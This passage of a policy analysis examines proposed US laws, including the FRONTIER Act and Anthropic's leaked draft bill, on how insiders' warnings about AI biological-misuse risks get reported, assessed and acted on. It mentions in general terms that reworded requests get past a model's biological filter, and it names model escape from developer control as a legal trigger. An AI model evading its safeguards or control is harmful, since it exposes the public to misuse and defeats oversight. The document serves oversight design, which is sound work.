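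The contractor would gain the most, followed by the software engineer who found the problem while fixing the testing system. A safety employee would gain better remedies and the right to tell a member of Congress. In New York, where the law already protects reports of danger, the changes would be smaller.

The House draft could also help her because it counts a failure of a model's safeguards as a critical safety incident even if nobody has been hurt. If her managers accepted that the filters had failed, the company would have 15 days to tell the federal testing centre. If it missed that deadline, she could report a clear breach of federal law without having to argue about how likely an attack was. But managers who sincerely rejected her finding would say that they had discovered no incident.

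Suppose S. 1792 becomes law, and an employee writes to the Federal Trade Commission and a senator about a weakness in her company's model. The company learns of her letters, and nobody punishes her. The commission files her letter, the senator's office sends a polite reply, and the model stays on sale with the same weakness. She has no claim against anyone, because the bill forbids retaliation and there has been none.

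The House draft would leave the insider in much the same position. The director of the federal testing centre must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and the draft creates no separate route for insiders. She might do better to approach the independent auditor that the draft would require large developers to hire. But the draft does not list auditors among the people she may safely tell, so she would have to persuade a court that the auditor was working for her employer and had the authority to investigate.

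## What rules would make someone act on a warning?

Whistleblower protection lets an insider speak, but other rules would have to make companies report dangers, make an office assess the reports and let someone restrict the model. No American proposal includes all three rules. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, comes closest because it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, but it would not require anyone to read an insider's letter.

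### Reporting a danger before anyone is hurt

A capability-reporting duty would require a company to tell an authority when it learned that a released model could help someone cause serious harm, even if no harm had happened yet. The authority would then learn of the danger even if every employee was too afraid to report it themselves.

Congress has moved away from treating a failure of a model's safeguards as a critical safety incident. The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives did so, but the FRONTIER Act does not. The act would still improve on the state laws by requiring companies to report stolen weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. But it would not require a company to report that its biological filter had stopped working.

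The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a requirement for large developers to report catastrophic risk from their models. The bill itself is weaker, because it requires the Commerce Department to set up a confidential channel for such reports but only requires developers to submit risk summaries through it for models they use in-house.

A House subcommittee has proposed a broader trigger for the military's own AI. According to Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), the Defense Department would collect reports of events in which an AI system causes, or "could foreseeably cause", unintended harm. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could make protected reports, including about classified systems. The protection for contractors is weak because it only rules out punishing someone "on the basis of that report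 alone". The department might still cancel the contract if it could find another reason.

If companies had to report any "dangerous capability", every case would start with an argument about how much the model helps people make biological weapons. It would be easier to establish that a safeguard the developer publicly promised had failed. The time limit for reporting could start when the evidence reasonably points to such a failure, as it does for defects in household products.

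A reporting duty could also backfire, because a company that must report what it finds has a reason to stop looking. To prevent this, lawmakers would also need to require regular tests of released models.

### Reassessing a released model

The FRONTIER Act includes a fairly detailed duty to reassess. It would apply to "very large" developers, meaning those that over three years have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire a licensed auditor to judge continually whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risk.

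If new information convinced the auditor that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the auditor would have seven days to tell the company and the Commerce Department. The company would then have seven days to describe its response, and the auditor another seven to say whether that response was good enough. Commerce would receive the company's response and the auditor's opinion within 21 days of the company getting the auditor's report, so the process could take four weeks. If the auditor concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

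All these deadlines start when the auditor changes its mind. The bill doesn't require an auditor to open an email from the biology evaluator, and it has no whistleblower section to protect her for sending it. Congress could fix this by making auditors log every credible warning and decide in writing, within a set time, whether their last finding still stands. A warning could count as credible if it gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the test: the model version, the safeguard, what happened and how often.

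### A secure office that has to answer

An insider also needs one place to take a biological warning. A single federal office could receive warnings from employees, contractors and outside evaluators, acknowledge them within a day or so, and be required to give each person a decision by a deadline. This would create a duty to assess warnings, the step where American law is weakest.

The FRONTIER Act would create part of such an office. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run a confidential channel that both developers and the public could use, but would have to review developers' reports and not the public's. The channel is for critical safety incidents, which don't include a broken filter.

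Warnings about biological misuse need unusual care because the evidence itself can be dangerous. To prove that a model gives expert-level help, an insider may have to hand over the exact requests that produce it and the model's answers. An ordinary complaints office might copy that file to a dozen people. A secure office would separate the hazardous details from the rest, keep them on an isolated system and show them only to a few reviewers. Some reviewers would need security clearances to compare the model's help with the government's classified information about weapons programmes.

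Few people have both a clearance and recent laboratory experience, and some of the best-qualified scientists test models for the developers, so the office would have to recruit before it was busy. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes the same point about federal AI regulation generally, arguing that nobody can build technical expertise in days or months once an emergency has begun.

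Experts can also disagree about what is hazardous. In 2011 a federal advisory board recommended removing key details from two papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals. A few months later, after seeing revised versions, it supported publishing both in full, although six of its 18 voting members objected to one. The office would need a rule for split decisions, such as repairing the safeguard before continuing the argument.

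Secrecy could hide inaction, because if only five people may read a warning and all five ignore it, nobody else can complain. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report to Congress from 2028, but the report would cover only incidents the Under Secretary had reviewed, so it would leave out unread warnings.

Without revealing any science, the office could publish how many warnings it received and upheld, how long each decision took, and how many deadlines it missed. An inspector general with the right clearance could read a sample of the files, including the rejected ones. If the office missed a deadline, the case should go to the inspector general automatically, and the insider should be free to tell the relevant committees of Congress.

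The office would have to cope with many mistaken warnings. In a hypothetical year, it receives 200 warnings, four of which describe a serious danger. A quick first review correctly passes on 90% of the serious warnings and wrongly passes on 5% of the others. About 13 cases would then go to a full test, and only three or four of them would be serious. The office could manage that many tests, but if a first review could trigger a suspension, it would wrongly suspend about ten models a year.

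### Audits and outside access

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. An auditor can compare a company's promises with its records, including what it did about earlier warnings. But the company will choose and pay the auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He also notes that the law gives the state no explicit power to write more detailed rules.

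Audits are also infrequent. If a problem is equally likely to arise on any day, an annual audit will find it about six months later on average. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal in Massachusetts for outside evaluations every four months, which would reduce the average wait to about two months. That is still a long time for a hosted model to stay on sale with a broken filter, so audits can't replace a channel for urgent warnings.

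The FRONTIER Act would reduce the conflict of interest by having the Commerce Department license the auditors of very large developers. The auditors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licences for poor work. They could also see unredacted records, question staff and hire specialists, such as a biosecurity laboratory, for part of the audit. But the sponsors intend the bill to override Illinois's audit rules, so a weak federal scheme could replace them.

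Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June, went further on evaluators' independence. It proposed that evaluators should be generally free to publish their concerns, including about how the developer treated them, as long as they protected confidential information (Anthropic, 2026). The government could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, making it harder for a company to choose a lenient one. Anthropic acknowledged that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Until it does, a legal right of access might bring in people who can read a safety report but lack the expertise to judge whether a model's virology answer would work.

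### Powers that increase in steps

Once an office has confirmed a danger, someone needs the authority to act on it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI, but that consensus centres on writing and publishing safety frameworks. There is much less agreement about who may restrict a model.

The sensible approach is to match the strength of the order to the strength of the evidence:

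1. On a specific and plausible warning, the authority could demand test records and access to the model.
2. If a test confirmed that a safeguard had failed, it could order a repair by a certain date.
3. If the repair failed, or the danger was serious, it could restrict the hazardous kind of help to users whose identity the company had checked.
4. If nothing narrower worked, it could suspend the hosted model.

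If reviewers think a warning has a 10% chance of being right, using a stricter filter for two weeks may be worthwhile, because the main downside is blocking some questions from students and researchers. Withdrawing the model from every customer probably wouldn't be justified at those odds.

Agreeing on the steps in advance helps. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) describes how this worked with bird flu in 2023, after the virus infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. Officials had already decided that sustained spread between people would trigger an emergency response. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised against alerting the president. The agreed trigger prevented a false alarm, and it would have made a real emergency harder to dismiss. He argues that nobody has prepared in this way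 for AI and biology.

The FRONTIER Act is strongest on the last two steps. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply only to certain users or uses, so the Secretary could block help with biology without restricting other uses. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals only if the Secretary found that the risk remained. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

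The bill defines an "imminent" risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The evaluator could argue that her finding qualifies even though she knows of no planned attack. On her reading, the risk is present as soon as the filter stops working, though a court might disagree.

The computing threshold is a more serious obstacle. Orders could apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that number but not lower it. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer. The government could therefore find one of those models dangerous and still have no power under the bill to suspend it. Anthropic's own framework has a lower threshold and suggests that a test of capabilities may make sense later.

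The bill is also vague about when a company must fix ordinary problems. Bullock criticised the June draft because a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations. The July bill would require a company to say what it intended to do, and would require Commerce to write rules on when corrective action was mandatory. Any duty to act on the recommendations would depend on those rules.

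### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Anthropic's draft of a federal bill set off a dispute about how hard it should be for the government to stop a model. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, after Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress.

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court.

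| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to restrict a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, after Commerce files a petition |
| When a restriction starts | As soon as the company receives the order | When the court grants one |
| Who checks the evaluators of the largest developers | Commerce licenses them | They certify themselves and register with Commerce |
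| When an evaluator must report an imminent risk | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Could a state court suspend a model over catastrophic risk? | Possibly, under general state law | No |

Critics objected most strongly to the court procedure. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would have decided every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now. The draft also barred state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, which could have ruled out the kind of public nuisance claim that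 California is trying against OpenAI.

An Anthropic spokesperson first said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic would eventually like in law. Mowshowitz was not satisfied, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it wants.

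The government's abrupt order on Fable 5 in June gave Anthropic some reason to want a judge involved. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, but it generally wouldn't let a court review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A company could therefore lose a product for weeks on weak evidence before a judge reviewed the decision.

Anthropic's June framework had already suggested a better compromise, in which the government could restrict a model immediately if the risk was imminent, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would protect the public while the court considered the evidence, and protect the company from a long suspension without court approval.

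### Liability and insurance

Lawmakers could instead make developers pay for the harm their models help cause, and let them choose their own precautions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) explains that people who expect to be held responsible have a reason to be careful, and that insurers can encourage safer practices through their prices and conditions. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that lacks a proper process for handling insiders' warnings.

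A company that ignored a warning would also be at greater risk in a lawsuit if the warning was on file. In September 2026, British Columbia accused OpenAI of failing to alert police to threats made on its platform before a mass shooting.

Liability works poorly for the worst biological risks because no company could pay for a pandemic. If a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic costing $5 trillion, the expected damage is $500 million, and society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. A developer with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $5 million, and it would have little financial reason to spend more than that.

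Victims would also struggle to prove their case. An outbreak can cross borders and continue for years, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that different companies may supply the model, make the DNA and run the experiment. Each could blame the others. Managers who fear lawsuits might even avoid writing down what they know.

Liability is still a useful addition to direct orders, and Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules should not shield a developer from it. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed auditors almost complete immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. That might persuade more firms to become auditors, but it would remove one of the few financial reasons for them to be strict. Commerce would therefore have to be willing to revoke the licences of lax auditors.

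### Weak evidence, overreach and cost

The evidence of biological uplift is mixed, so sceptics can fairly ask why the government should restrict anything. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that his company initially favoured transparency laws because rules written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. In the Carnegie report on California's law, Ziosi and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because waiting could also expose people to serious harm.

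This is a good argument against suspending models on thin evidence, but a weak one against making someone examine a warning, because examining warnings is how officials would get better evidence. Officials can also order a developer to repair a broken filter without settling the debate about uplift. The developer might object, perhaps correctly, that its filter was never necessary, but then it should say so openly and stop telling the public that the filter protects them.

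An administration could also use these powers against a company it disliked. Anthropic's framework suggests holding models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards. It also suggests the option of letting the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and never on its own view of the danger. That would limit abuse but also stop the agency from acting directly on an insider's evidence, however strong. The insider would first have to convince an independent evaluator.

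The FRONTIER Act limits continuous audits to the largest developers because small ones couldn't easily afford them. A duty to report a known safeguard failure would cost a small company much less. Even a start-up with very few staff can be dangerous if it strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model.

Academic biology needs lighter rules. A university team that builds a protein-design tool may have no lawyers and no way to monitor its users, and heavy rules might stop it from sharing useful work. The secure office could offer such teams confidential advice before they release a tool. Panjabi also proposes watermarking and tracing for biological design tools, and wider screening at DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. Screening puts much of the work on businesses that handle physical materials rather than on every researcher who writes software.

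No order can recall an open-weight model. A FRONTIER Act order would cover modified versions unless it excluded them, and would bind anyone who knew about it and was working with the developer. It might apply to a cloud company that hosted the model for the developer, but not to a stranger running a downloaded copy at home. For open-weight models, the secure office would be most useful for passing on warnings. It could tell DNA suppliers and health agencies what to look for, which an insider often can't do without risking her job.

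### The evaluator's warning, day by day

Suppose Congress combined the best parts of these proposals in one law that also protected outside evaluators from retaliation by developers. The biology evaluator works for a testing company, and the model is hosted. The deadlines and test results below are illustrative.

- Day 0: The evaluator finds that reworded requests get past the model's biological filter. She warns the developer and the secure office at the same time. Her cover sheet names the model version and the failed safeguard, and a sealed file contains the requests and answers.
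- Day 1: The office acknowledges the warning and tells the developer to keep its logs. A scientist on duty reads the sealed file, and the developer checks whether any customer has used the same method. If someone appeared to be making a weapon, the office would call the FBI and seek a suspension that day.
- Day 3: Two cleared reviewers with no ties to the developer decide that the warning is specific enough to test. The developer's managers must reply in writing. They accept that some answers got through, but doubt that these would help anyone in a laboratory.
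- Day 10: The reviewers finish their own test. The developer had said publicly that its filter blocked at least 95% of such requests, but it blocks only 150 of the reviewers' 200, or 75%. If the public figure were right, they would have expected about 190, give or take three or so, so bad luck can't explain the result. They record the uplift as uncertain and tell the evaluator that they have confirmed a safeguard failure.
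- Day 11: The office orders a repair within five days. Until then, only users whose identity the developer has checked can get this kind of biological help. Everyone can still use the model for other things. The developer may ask for a quick hearing, and the restriction will end after ten days unless a judge extends it.
- Day 16: The reviewers test the repaired filter with requests that its engineers have never seen. It blocks 193 of 200, and the office lifts the restriction. If the repair had failed, the office would have asked the judge for more time or for a suspension.
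- Day 20: The evaluator and the developer receive written reasons. The office warns other developers about the weakness without passing on the requests.
- Day 90: The developer's auditor checks that the filter still works. An inspector general reads the file, and the office adds the case to its public figures.

The managers never have to agree with the evaluator about uplift. If the filter had passed the test on day 10, she would have received that result in writing, the developer would have kept selling the model unchanged, and neither she nor her firm would have lost the contract over her honest mistake.
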